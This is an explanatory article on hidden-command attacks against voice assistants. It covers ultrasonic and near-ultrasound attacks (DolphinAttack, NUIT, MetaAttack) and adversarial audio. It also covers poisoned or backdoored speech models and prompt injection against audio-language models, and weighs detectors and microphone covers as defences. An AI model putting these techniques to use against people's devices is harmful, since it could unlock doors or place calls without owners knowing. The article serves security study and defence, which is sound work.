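# Hidden audio commands, poisoned training data and the security of voice assistants

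## How a voice assistant hears, decides and acts

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them. Well-known examples include Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri. They run on phones, smart speakers, watches and cars, and people use them to set timers, play music, make calls, buy things and operate lights, heating and locks. People don't have to touch the device to use it, because its microphone picks up any sound that reaches it, from any person or loudspeaker. The assistant has to infer from that sound whether someone has made a request and what it was.

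Between 2017 and 2026, security researchers published many ways to make assistants act on commands their owners never gave. Some attacks use sound that people cannot hear. Others alter speech or music so slightly that a listener notices nothing wrong, but a model detects an instruction. Attackers can also plant a hidden rule in the model during its training, or put the instruction in a calendar invitation that the assistant later reads. The harm depends on what the owner has connected, so attackers have little reason to target an assistant that can only give the weather forecast and much more reason to target one that can open a door, send email or move money.

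Every attack enters somewhere along a chain of hardware and software. This section traces what happens along that chain when a person in a kitchen asks the assistant to unlock the front door.

### From air pressure to numbers

Sound is a rapid change in air pressure. Its frequency is how many times per second the pressure rises and falls, measured in hertz (Hz) or thousands of hertz (kHz). Humans hear from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and the upper limit falls with age. Sound above about 20 kHz is ultrasound. Near-ultrasound, from roughly 16 to 20 kHz, is harder to hide because some people hear it, but many ordinary loudspeakers can play it. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) kept their inaudible commands out of the band from 18 to 20 kHz because children can still hear it.

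A voice assistant picks up speech with a microphone, usually a tiny one on a chip. Inside the microphone, a thin membrane faces a fixed plate with holes in it, and the pair hold a nearly constant electric charge. Air pressure bends the membrane, which changes the gap and produces an electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the audible range, and a converter measures the filtered signal at regular intervals and records each measurement as a number. Zhang and colleagues give 44,100 measurements a second as typical. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its measurement rate, which in this case is about 22 kHz. In 2017 Apple described a Siri detector that used 16,000 measurements a second, which limits it to frequencies up to 8 kHz.

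A spoken command sent as ultrasound can reach the software even though the filter is meant to remove ultrasound. The microphone and amplifier distort strong ultrasound before the filter acts, and the distortion can leave a copy of the command among the audible frequencies.

Noise and loudness are measured in decibels (dB). A decibel figure is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two powers. If a voice reaches the microphone with ten times the power of a television in the background, the logarithm of the ratio is 1, so the voice is 10 dB above the noise. If the two have equal power, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so 0 dB here means equal power, not silence. At −10 dB, the television has ten times the power of the voice. An instruction mixed into a song at 20 dB below the music has a hundredth of the music's power. When a paper gives the loudness of a single sound, such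 as 60 dB, the figure is normally relative to a standard reference close to the faintest sound a person can hear.

### The wake word

The device now has a stream of numbers, but it does not treat them as a request until it detects the wake word, the phrase that opens a conversation.

Apple described in 2017 how a detector of this kind works. A small neural network runs all the time on a low-power processor. It takes in about a fifth of a second of sound at once and estimates which of some twenty classes of sound it contains. The program adds up the scores along the sequence of sounds in "Hey Siri". If the total passes a threshold, the main processor wakes and a larger network repeats the test. After a near miss, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, which helps an owner who repeats the phrase but would also help anyone else who did so.

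Setting the threshold is a compromise between waking by mistake and ignoring the owner, so the 2017 system had further checks. It used voice matching, which compares the voice with phrases that the owner has recorded, and the main recogniser on Apple's servers sent the phone back to sleep if it detected something else, such as "Hey Seriously". Apple describes a similar sequence for iOS 17. A larger model re-examines the candidate phrase, personal devices such as the iPhone match the voice, and a last step checks the whole utterance to determine whether the speaker was addressing Siri. For voice matching, the owner says five sample phrases, the device stores a statistical summary of the voice, and later speech must be close enough to that summary. Apple says the aim is to reduce false triggers by people other than the owner. Voice matching is a limited defence against an attacker because it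 measures resemblance, so a recording of the owner could pass.

Alexa divides the work differently. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker sends no audio to the cloud until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. Then a light turns blue and the device streams the request, along with a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word. The British version of the page, *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*, describes a second check for the wake word in the cloud, which has more computing power. Follow Up Mode lets a person make further requests without repeating the wake word, so the wake word protects only the start of a conversation. Amazon turns this mode on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the version of Alexa built around large language models.

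### Two ways from sound to meaning

Once the device is awake, the assistant has to work out what the person wants. Two designs are in use.

In the older design, which engineers call a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text and passes it to a language model or to simpler software that interprets commands. In the newer design, a single audio-language model takes the sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) describes how these models combine sound with text. Some convert sound into items from a fixed list, which the language model handles much as it handles pieces of words. Others map acoustic features directly into the numerical space the model uses for text, and a few combine both methods.

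Products mix these designs. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes three options. One is a cascade, and another is a single model that interprets audio, decides what to do and speaks. The third, GPT-Live, is a hybrid that handles the conversation itself but delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend.

A transcript keeps the words but drops nearly everything else, including who spoke, their tone, their distance from the microphone and the background noise. Losing these details makes speech harder to understand, but the transcript can be inspected. OpenAI recommends the cascade to developers who want to store the transcript or run policy checks before the assistant responds. An audio-language model keeps the voice and tone, and can act on them without producing text that a person could check afterwards.

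Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Are the Trigger* that the inner layers of a cascade's speech recogniser retain information about the speaker even when the transcript omits it. Someone who has tampered with the recogniser can use that information to decide which transcripts to falsify.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared how audio-language models and cascades behave on ordinary requests. It paired three of the models with cascades that used the same underlying language model, so that any difference came from the handling of sound. One model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both mislabelled a news story, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade. Billa also found that the literal transcript formed inside the models' layers.

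The evidence on noise conflicts. When Billa added a babble of voices at 0 dB, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4% to 80.2% on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, while a cascade built on the Whisper recogniser lost 2.6 points. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports the opposite for spoken questions in Korean, where the one audio-language model in the comparison beat a closely matched cascade at every noise level. The model already led at 20 dB, where noise does little damage, so resistance to noise probably doesn't fully explain its lead. The paper describes this result as preliminary.

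For a voice-controlled lock, the kind of mistake may matter more than the error rate. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), an audio-language model often recovered the purpose of a request that a speech recogniser had garbled, but in one example it identified the correct action and replaced "rap" with "rock". A similar mistake with a lock would be performing the right action on the wrong door. The models discussed here are mostly small or older, and none of the figures should be taken as a measurement of an assistant on sale in 2026.

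### From words to the bolt

The assistant then chooses an action. According to Zhang and colleagues, each system in 2017 had a list of acceptable commands, with an action defined in advance for each. A language model has more freedom because it composes its own tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do something.

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and described a routing system that picks a language model for each customer request. It said the models can make several calls to other services in a row, for example to reserve a table for lunch and then text a friend. One misleading sentence can therefore set off more than one action. Alexa+ can also operate the websites of some companies that offer no programming interface.

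For the front door, the call is a message known in Amazon's documentation for device makers as a directive. It contains the operation's name, a device identifier and information that authenticates the customer. The directive goes to an add-on, a program that the lock's manufacturer typically supplies. The add-on checks the authentication and contacts the lock, usually through the manufacturer's cloud service, and the bolt moves. In its instructions for locks, Amazon lists three states (locked, unlocked and jammed) and asks for an interim reply when the bolt needs more than five seconds. Unlocking is off until someone enables it in the Alexa app.

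The authentication depends on a linked account. The owner earlier signed in to the lock maker's service and allowed Alexa to use it through OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one company act on a customer's account at another without holding the password. Alexa can then present proof of that permission with every directive. The proof identifies the account making the request but not the person who spoke, and Amazon's description of the directive lists no field for the speaker. As far as the documented fields go, the lock maker receives the same message whether the command came from the owner, a visitor or a loudspeaker that nobody in the kitchen can hear.

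### Where an attacker can get in

The microphone is the first component an attacker can exploit. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) lists two kinds of attack on it: commands carried on frequencies people cannot hear, and commands carried by a laser beam aimed at the microphone. In both cases the recogniser may be correctly transcribing a command that is in the signal, so a more accurate recogniser would not stop these attacks.

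Further along, an attacker can target the model's input. An audio adversarial example is a recording that someone has altered slightly so that a model makes an error of the attacker's choosing. Finding the right alteration is easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each small change in the sound affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and may have to learn from the model's answers. Another option is transfer, in which a recording built against one model also works on another. Chen and colleagues assume white-box access. This is less demanding than it sounds, because many companies publish their models or closely related ones, and recordings that the team made locally also worked on commercial voice agents.

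An attacker can also compromise a voice assistant during training, before the victim says anything. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The purpose is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger is present, such as a certain sound or person's voice. Because the model otherwise works normally, ordinary testing is likely to miss the fault. Krčo and colleagues say an attacker could get in through a compromised model provider, a malicious insider or a poisoned later stage of training.

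The last opening is the messages and services that the assistant reads. A language model receives the user's request together with the material it is working on, with no dependable boundary between them. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing instructions in the material, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Chen and colleagues distinguish direct injection, by a person who is using the model, from indirect injection, by an outsider who controls only something the model will process. A recording that a user uploads for a summary can carry an indirect injection, as can an email. The attack through a recording is both a prompt injection and an audio adversarial example, so these openings overlap.

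### Questions to put to each case

Success rates from different papers are rarely comparable, because "success" can mean anything from causing a wrong word in a transcript to opening a door. Readers can see how the papers differ by asking five questions.

1. What access does the attacker need? Zhang and colleagues assumed no contact with the device and no help from the owner, but they did assume a suitable loudspeaker nearby and knowledge of the device model. Other attacks need a model's parameters, a hand in its training or merely the owner's email address.

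2. Was the test over the air, meaning that a loudspeaker played the sound and a microphone picked it up? Feeding a file straight to a model is easier. Echoes, background noise and the loudspeaker itself all change the waveform, and a finely calculated alteration may not survive them.

3. Did the researchers attack a product or a bare model? A bare model has no wake word, no voice matching and no request for confirmation. A result on one shows that a weakness exists, but the rest of the product might still have stopped the attack.

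4. What would a bystander notice? The attacking sound is only part of the answer. An Echo lights up when it records, and most assistants reply aloud. Zhang and colleagues considered this and proposed commands that first turn down the volume and dim the screen.

5. What action resulted? Waking an assistant, placing a call and unlocking a door are separate achievements, and a demonstration on one device says little about the next. The *DolphinAttack* team tried its attacks on 16 types of device, and its claim was that each attack succeeded on at least one recognition system, which is a good deal less than all of them.

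## DolphinAttack: spoken commands carried on ultrasound

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China made Siri, Alexa, Google Now and several other assistants respond to commands that nobody in the room could hear. Their method, which they called DolphinAttack, relies on distortion inside the microphone that produces a speech signal from strong ultrasound.

### How a microphone makes speech out of ultrasound

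Two steady tones are enough to show the effect. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, use one at 38 kHz and one at 40 kHz, both far above human hearing. A perfect microphone would multiply the incoming sound by a fixed number. Both tones would come out at their original frequencies, and the low-pass filter would remove them. Real microphones and amplifiers behave nearly this way with audible sound, but strong ultrasound produces an extra part that depends on the square of the input:

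output = A·s + B·s²

Here s is the incoming sound, A is the ordinary amplification and B sets the strength of the distortion. Call the two tones a and b, so that s = a + b. Then

s² = a² + b² + 2ab

Squaring a tone gives a constant plus a tone at twice the frequency, so a² adds a tone at 76 kHz and b² adds one at 80 kHz. The product 2ab adds a tone at the sum of the two frequencies, 78 kHz, and another at their difference, 2 kHz. The filter removes everything at 38 kHz and above. This leaves a constant, which makes no sound, and the 2 kHz tone, which was not present in the air of the room.

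Speech takes the same route. Let v(t) be the voice signal, written v for short. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, much as an AM radio station does with a radio wave, and also plays the bare carrier. With f for the carrier's frequency and θ for 2πft, the sound in the air is

s = v·cos θ + cos θ = (1 + v)·cos θ

The linear part of the microphone's output, A·s, stays up around the carrier frequency, so the filter removes it. The squared part is

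B·s² = B·(1 + v)²·cos² θ = (B/2)·(1 + v)²·(1 + cos 2θ)

The cos 2θ part lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the filter removes that too. This leaves

(B/2)·(1 + v)² = (B/2)·(v² + 2v + 1)

The 1 produces no sound. The term 2v is the command, restored to its normal pitch, where the recogniser can process it. The term v² is distortion that a person speaking in the room would not produce. Without the bare carrier, the same steps would leave only v².

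The distortion, v², rarely spoils the command, 2v, because it is weak. The ratio between them is v/2, so when v is 0.2 the distortion is a tenth as strong as the command. Much of it also falls on frequencies that the voice already occupies. A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz has components at 240 Hz, 360 Hz and so on, and the sums and differences of these frequencies are also multiples of 120 Hz. But some of the distortion falls close to 0 Hz, where human speech has almost no energy, and one kind of detector checks for it there.

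To measure the quality of the recovered speech, Zhang and colleagues used a phone to record a computer voice saying "Hey", once from an ordinary loudspeaker and once from ultrasound, and compared both recordings with the original. On a standard measure of distortion, the ordinary recording scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic one 7.6. Recognisers can usually handle scores below 8, so the ultrasonic recording was only just good enough.

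Earlier in 2017, Roy and two colleagues had used the same distortion in a system called BackDoor to send data to unmodified microphones and to jam recordings. DolphinAttack's advance was to use the distortion to deliver spoken commands that an assistant would obey.

### What the assistants accepted

The team tested 16 devices running seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice, Huawei's HiVoice, Microsoft's Cortana and Alexa. One test used ultrasound to deliver a command to an assistant that a person had already woken by hand, and the other used it to deliver the wake word. An attempt counted as a success only if the assistant recognised every word.

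The team varied the commands by device. They told phones and watches to call a number, an iPad to start a video call, a laptop to open a website and a Windows PC to switch to airplane mode. They gave an Audi Q3 a navigation command in Chinese and the Amazon Echo the command "Open the back door". Alexa recognised the sentence, but the team does not report that a door opened. Other commands did trigger real actions, including a FaceTime call from an iPhone and a phone disconnecting from its network.

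Most tests took place in a laboratory with about 55 dB of background noise. The device lay on a table with its most susceptible microphone facing a bench loudspeaker. These are the greatest distances at which a selection of devices responded:

| Device | Assistant | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
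| Nexus 7 tablet | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p laptop | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | built-in system | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 cm |

Siri appears at both ends of the table, so the assistant's software cannot explain most of the spread in distance. The microphone and the circuits behind it matter more. Even two iPhone SEs with the same specification differed somewhat, with commands working at up to 30 cm on one and 21 cm on the other. DolphinAttack states in its discussion that the commands worked on all the tested hardware, but its results record a failure on the iPhone 6 Plus, and it later cites that phone's microphone as an example of good resistance.

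Background noise disrupted commands more than wake words, because a longer command gives the recogniser more words to get wrong. In tests with an Apple Watch and recorded background sounds, "Hey Siri" worked every time at office and café noise levels and 90% of the time at street level (75 to 85 dB). The command to turn on airplane mode worked every time in the office, 80% of the time in the café and 30% on the street. Language made little difference, at least with the watch 20 cm from the loudspeaker. Average success rates for three phrases were between 96% and 100% across English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish.

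Siri applied voice matching to its wake word, whereas the Echo responded to anyone who said "Alexa". The team enrolled one computer voice with Siri and tried 89 others, of which 35 (39%) woke it. They also assembled a working "Hey Siri" from fragments of other words spoken in the enrolled voice. Once awake, Siri no longer checked the speaker, and all 89 voices could give it a command. These results show that an attacker may not need a recording of the owner. However, the 39% success rate comes from one old iPhone and an artificial "owner", so it isn't an estimate of how often a stranger would pass for a real person.

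The equipment that reached the longest distances was bulky. To test whether someone could attack while walking past, the team used a Samsung phone to transmit the commands. The phone controlled an Apple Watch from 2 cm away, and adding a small amplifier and ultrasonic emitter extended the range to 27 cm. That is close enough to attack a watch worn by the next person in a queue, but not a speaker across a living room.

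### Why distance is hard to gain in silence

Song and Mittal, two researchers at Princeton, independently built a similar attack in the same year. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), they tested one Android phone and one Amazon Echo in a closed meeting room, repeating each command 50 times. The phone, 3 metres away, switched to airplane mode on all 50 attempts. The Echo, 2 metres away, added milk to a shopping list on 40. They attributed the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. Their repeated trials at a fixed distance are better evidence of reliability than a single maximum distance would be.

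Raising the loudspeaker's power about 2.6 times increased the measured range from 222 to 354 cm for the phone and from 145 to 239 cm for the Echo. Both ranges grew by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of 2.6. On that pattern, doubling the distance takes four times the power.

Loudspeakers distort in the same way as microphones, so a loudspeaker driven hard enough squares the signal itself and emits the command as audible speech. In the simple model above, doubling the attack's range requires doubling the amplitude of the ultrasound. The amplitude of the audible leak grows with the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, so it quadruples, making the leak 12 dB louder. As an attacker turns up the volume, the command therefore becomes audible well before the attack can reach the far end of the house.

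Roy and colleagues confirmed the leak by asking five volunteers to stand at marked places in a building and judge how loud it was. They also write that the Princeton attack reached 10 feet only by becoming partly audible. Song and Mittal call their commands inaudible but describe no listening test.

Roy's team reduced the leak by dividing the signal among many loudspeakers. If one loudspeaker plays only the carrier and another only the voice-bearing ultrasound, neither can produce the term 2v, because that term needs both. The two signals combine in the victim's microphone to produce the command. The second loudspeaker still leaks v², a garbled but noticeable sound, so the team cut the voice into narrow frequency bands and divided them among different loudspeakers. Squaring a narrow band produces mostly very low frequencies, which people hear poorly, and a program chose the bands so that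 the total leak stayed below the threshold of hearing.

The team built an array of 61 small ultrasonic speakers and used it to send 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to phones while recorded household and office noises played. The Echo woke on half the attempts at 24 feet (about 7 metres). The greatest distances were 27 feet for Siri and 30 feet for S Voice. The team measured the leak at 5 to 10 dB below the hearing threshold, compared with about 5 dB above it when they did not divide the voice. They attributed the limit on range to their amplifier.

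The paper's introduction describes a hypothetical attacker who opens a garage while parked in the street. The experiments partly support this scenario. The attack worked across a large room and from outside a house with open windows, but failed when doors and windows were shut. The team suspected more power would overcome this but did not test it. For devices that check the speaker's voice, they also assumed that the attacker could already imitate the owner.

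Later attacks have worked from farther away or used smaller equipment. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) lists a later Zhejiang system that reached 19.8 metres with an iPhone X and 10 metres with an iPhone SE. That system used 40 speakers and an external power supply, which would be hard to hide in a café. According to the same paper, earlier portable rigs reached no more than 3 metres.

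Ning and colleagues' own device, MetaAttack, fits in a travel bag. It sends the ultrasound through a 3D-printed acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose small internal shapes control how sound passes, which filters out the audible leak and concentrates the ultrasound. Across five assistants, including Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, the average success rate was 76% at 8.85 metres. Ning and colleagues send each command five times to improve the odds. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time, but they probably aren't, because all five are likely to fail if the phone's microphone suppresses ultrasound or the phone lies behind an obstacle.

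MetaAttack weakens the objection that a silent attack must be either short-range or conspicuous, but it still needs purpose-built equipment and a voice that the device will accept. Some other teams have avoided such equipment by playing near-ultrasound through ordinary loudspeakers, and others have sent commands through tabletops.

### Looking for the squared term

A defence that leaves the microphone unchanged has to distinguish an ultrasonic command, recorded as 2v + v², from an ordinary voice, recorded as v. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the two kinds of recording differed between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and trained a small classifier on 15 features of the sound. It classified every test recording correctly, but the test set held only seven attacks and seven normal recordings. Those 14 recordings, and the ten used for training, were all of "Hey Siri" in computer voices. A detector that catches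 only 65% of attacks would still catch all seven about one time in twenty, so the result suggests that detection is possible but is little evidence of how well it works.

Roy and colleagues based their detector, LipRead, directly on the formula. It uses three signs of v²:

- Energy below 50 Hz. Squaring a voice puts energy there, and a person speaking puts in almost none.
- A match between that energy and the voice. The low-frequency energy rises and falls with the command, which the rumble of a fan or an air conditioner does not do.
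- Lopsided waves. A square is never negative, so v² pushes the signal upwards. If v swings between 0.5 and −0.5, then 2v + v² swings between 1.25 and −0.75.

The team needed all three signs because an attacker can interfere with any one of them. For example, noise below 50 Hz hides the match with the voice, but it also adds energy where the detector checks for silence. The team made about 4,000 altered attack recordings, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more careful distortions, and compared them with 450 ordinary spoken words. With only the first two signs, some attacks remained too close to real speech, so they added the third.

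Roy's team then recorded five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks. They report overall precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks, as 97% in the paper's introduction and 98% in its evaluation. They report recall, the share of attacks caught, as 98% and 99% in the same sections. Very loud background noise caused a few more false alarms, but the detector still caught nearly all the attacks. The team acknowledges that they could not prove mathematically that no attack would get past it.

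Precision in such a test is a poor guide to precision in a home, because more than half of the recorded hours were attacks, whereas most households may never experience one. If a detector wrongly rejects 1% of genuine commands and a family gives 20 commands a day, the family would get a false alarm about every five days, and nearly all its alarms would be false.

A more serious problem is that the signs depend on the microphone. In 2021, several members of the DolphinAttack team found that the lopsidedness showed up on a Samsung phone but not on an iPhone 4S or an iPhone SE. They also cite a report by another group that an attacker can conceal all three signs. In 2025, Ning and colleagues recorded one ultrasonic command 30 times on different devices and calculated LipRead's three features. The values differed between devices by 17%, 22% and 81%, and the combined score classed the attack as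 genuine speech on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro. Ning's group was promoting a competing defence, so an independent repetition would be welcome. Still, both groups found the same weakness, which is expected because B is a property of the circuit and each manufacturer uses a different one.

### Comparing several microphones

*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) relies on how sound travels rather than on the circuit. A device blocks ultrasound much more than speech. At 500 Hz a sound wave is nearly 70 cm long and bends easily around a speaker 10 cm wide. At 25 kHz it is about 1.4 cm long, so little of it reaches the far side. Air also absorbs ultrasound faster. A spoken command therefore reaches all the microphones at similar strength, while an ultrasonic one is strong on the near side and weak on the far side. This difference remains after each microphone has turned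 the ultrasound into speech, and EarArray measures it at that stage.

The team reports 99% accuracy in detecting attacks and almost 98% in identifying which quarter of the room they came from. The tests used five commands from 25 volunteers, mostly in an office, at distances of up to 3 metres. Because commercial devices did not let the researchers record from each microphone separately, they built their own, a cylinder with one microphone on top and four around the side and a phone-shaped block with three. The popular smart speakers they surveyed had all their microphones on the top surface, where the shadow is less useful. The 99% figure therefore applies to a layout that manufacturers could adopt but that the Echo of the time did not have. The phone-shaped version's accuracy was at least 96.8%.

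An attacker can fill in the shadow by playing the same command from both sides of the device. When two arrays of ultrasonic speakers did this from equal distances, EarArray's accuracy fell to 91.1% and it caught 85.7% of the attacks. Three years earlier, Roy and colleagues had tried and dropped a defence based on the same idea as EarArray, partly because two opposed beams defeated it and partly because many devices have only one or two microphones. The attack is awkward to carry out because it takes two sets of equipment and a good idea of where the device stands, though the location may not be much of an obstacle if the device sits in the same place every day. Accuracy stayed above 97% when there was a wall nearby or an object in the path of the ultrasound.

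### Keeping ultrasound out

Both kinds of detector look for distortion that the microphone has already introduced, but different hardware could prevent it. Zhang and colleagues suggest microphones that respond less to ultrasound. Their results from the iPhone 6 Plus support the idea, since no command got through and the wake word worked only from 2 cm. They also propose a circuit ahead of the filter that would detect a voice carried on ultrasound, reconstruct it and subtract it from the signal. Roy's team point out that one extra microphone for ultrasound would be enough to detect an attack, because it could pick up the original signal directly. None of these methods relies on subtle traces in the recording, so they should be harder to fool. But the teams did not build these circuits, and a new design would not protect the speakers and phones that people already own.

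*SUAD* (2025) describes another possible defence, an inaudible ultrasonic signal that disrupts ultrasonic commands but leaves normal speech intact. Because an attack can come at any time and on any frequency, the researchers varied both at random while training the system that generates the signal. They report that it blocked more than 98% of attacks on six smartphones. The *EarArray* team had objected to an earlier defence of this type because it had to emit ultrasound constantly, which they associate with headaches, nausea and hearing loss in people and with distress to pets. The same objection would apply to SUAD's signal if it were left on all day.

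A cover over the microphone needs neither power nor access to the device's software. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning and colleagues print one in resin, using the same family of acoustic structures that MetaAttack uses to send commands. Its small cavities absorb sound at frequencies set by their depth. Each cavity absorbs a band only 1 or 2 kHz wide, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13. The researchers set three in a row with gaps of a tenth of a millimetre, which made the cavities affect one another and widened each band nearly fourfold. In simulation, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. Side channels let ordinary speech in, and the devices recognised every genuine command from the 20 volunteers.

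The cover's second part, a coiled passage, counters audio adversarial examples by amplifying sound between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz. According to the researchers, such attacks usually place their alterations in that band, and speech depends on it less. Overamplifying the alterations distorts them and spoils the attack. The cover also blocks commands sent by laser because its resin is opaque.

The team fitted covers to nine phones and smart speakers and made 30 attempts with each attack. The covers stopped every ultrasonic attack at the distances for which the original researchers had claimed success, and more than 93% at half a metre. They stopped over 97% of the adversarial examples from 10 cm. These are the strongest results for any of these defences, but they all come from controlled conditions. For comparison, the paper repeats the success rates of the original attacks, which were mostly on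 older devices. It gives no success rates for its own nine devices without the cover, so a phone that would have ignored the ultrasound anyway counts as a success for the cover.

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the cover. It works on fixed frequency bands, so an attacker may be able to get around it by changing frequency. It is also bulky. The phone version, which clips onto the bottom edge, is 4 cm long and 1.5 cm thick. The cover does not protect against electromagnetic interference, which can inject a signal into the circuit without sound. It could also disable features that rely on ultrasound, such as gesture recognition.

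MetaGuardian also provides the most recent evidence on named devices. The nine it tested include the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot, all on the market before 2025 and some still on sale that year. A few attacks from half a metre away got past the covers, so at least some of these devices still turned ultrasound into commands eight years after DolphinAttack. It is unclear how far away an attacker could stand from a device without a cover. No test of a model launched in 2026 appears to have been published.

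## Inaudible commands from ordinary loudspeakers and through tabletops

Most of the ultrasonic attacks in the previous section needed special equipment with a clear path through the air to the device. Later researchers got around this by playing near-ultrasound through ordinary phones, laptops and televisions, or by hiding a small vibrating disc under a table and sending the ultrasound through the tabletop.

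### Using the victim's own loudspeaker

In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu's *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* showed that sound from ordinary consumer loudspeakers can take control of voice assistants. The attacker hides the sound in an app, web page or video that the victim's device plays, so the attacker can be in another country.

Consumer devices can produce frequencies up to about 22 kHz, and most adults hear little above 16 kHz. That leaves a band about 6 kHz wide for a hidden command, which is too narrow for a DolphinAttack signal. DolphinAttack uses a voice to vary the strength of a carrier, which puts one copy of the voice above the carrier's frequency and another below. Siri needed voice frequencies up to 6 kHz to recognise its wake word, so the two copies would take up 12 kHz and people would hear the lower one. Xia and colleagues sent only one copy, as some radio systems do, and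 distortion in the microphone still recovered the command.

The audio file's format can also affect whether a command works. MP3 and WMA compression discards much of the sound that people cannot hear, and Siri did not respond to commands stored in those formats. It did respond to commands in uncompressed files and in AAC, another common compressed format. Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana, which need a narrower range of voice frequencies, responded to commands in all five formats tested.

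*The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant*, an article on the electronics site Hackster, says that voice calls and Zoom meetings can carry the attack too. The NUIT paper reports no test over a call. A video call could carry the command only if the service's compression preserved the near-ultrasound, and ordinary telephone calls carry only frequencies far below 16 kHz.

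### Attacking the same device or one nearby

The paper calls the attack NUIT-1 when a device's loudspeaker plays a command that its own microphone picks up, and NUIT-2 when another device in the room picks it up.

A self-attack must be quick, because an assistant mutes its loudspeaker or turns it down after detecting its wake word so that it can hear the user. This also silences the attacker's command. Xia and colleagues measured the delay between detection and muting or turning down 100 times on each assistant. The shortest was 0.77 seconds, on Google Assistant, and Siri took between 0.82 and 1.53 seconds. In tests of different languages, the team used synthetic speech at 330 words a minute, which fits about four words into 0.77 seconds. That is enough to open a door, read out a message or call a saved contact, but not to dial most full telephone numbers. The longest number that worked on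 Siri had five digits in English, nine in Chinese and three in French or Spanish.

The assistant's spoken reply could also reveal the attack. On an iPhone, Siri's replies have a separate volume setting from music and video, so the attacker's first command can make the replies almost silent while leaving the loudspeaker loud enough to deliver a second command. Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana use one setting for replies and media, so turning down the replies also turns down the attack. If the attack comes from another device, the attacker can turn down the target without affecting the source.

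Of the 17 devices in the paper's summary, ten accepted commands from their own loudspeaker, but only three of them, the iPhone 8, X and XR, did so without an audible reply. Sixteen accepted commands from another device. In one demonstration, a web page open on an iMac made a nearby LG phone unlock a smart lock.

The range depended heavily on both devices. These are the greatest distances, in centimetres, at which at least 80% of attempts worked:

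| Loudspeaker | iPhone XR | Pixel 3 | Echo Dot | LG V35 phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| iMac | 13 | 13 | 50 | 390 |
| Dell laptop | failed | 25 | 90 | 300 |
| Ford Fusion car | 30 | 102 | 210 | 320 |
| Samsung television | 35 | 120 | 350 | 460 |

A television could therefore reach an Echo Dot across a living room, but an iPhone only if the phone lay almost next to the screen. Xia and colleagues attribute the shorter ranges on phones to voice matching, which rejects a wake word that is too distorted. This can't be the whole explanation, because the LG ran the same phone version of Google Assistant as the Pixel and responded from much farther away. The LG's microphone probably accounts for much of the difference.

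Because of voice matching, the attacker also needs the wake word in a voice the phone will accept. The team assumed that an attacker would have a sample of the owner's voice, and tested the attack by recording its own members and targeting their phones. The experiments therefore do not show an outsider getting past Siri's check.

The attack has several limits. The self-attacks required a volume of at least 70 to 80%, depending on the device. When one phone played the attack to another 25 cm away in café-level noise, the wake word worked 80% of the time and the command only 40%. Music or speech in the same recording can drown out the command, so the attacker has to place it in a silent stretch. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young people may hear the commands.

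In March 2026, another study reported that near-ultrasound could also carry hidden speech to speech-driven language models.

### What the iPhone 6 Plus reveals about defences

NUIT failed on the iPhone 6 Plus, the phone that had also resisted DolphinAttack. Xia and colleagues traced the failure to the phone's microphone amplifier. When they played a steady tone at increasing volume, the amplifier began to distort it only at 115 dB, compared with 73 dB on an iPhone X.

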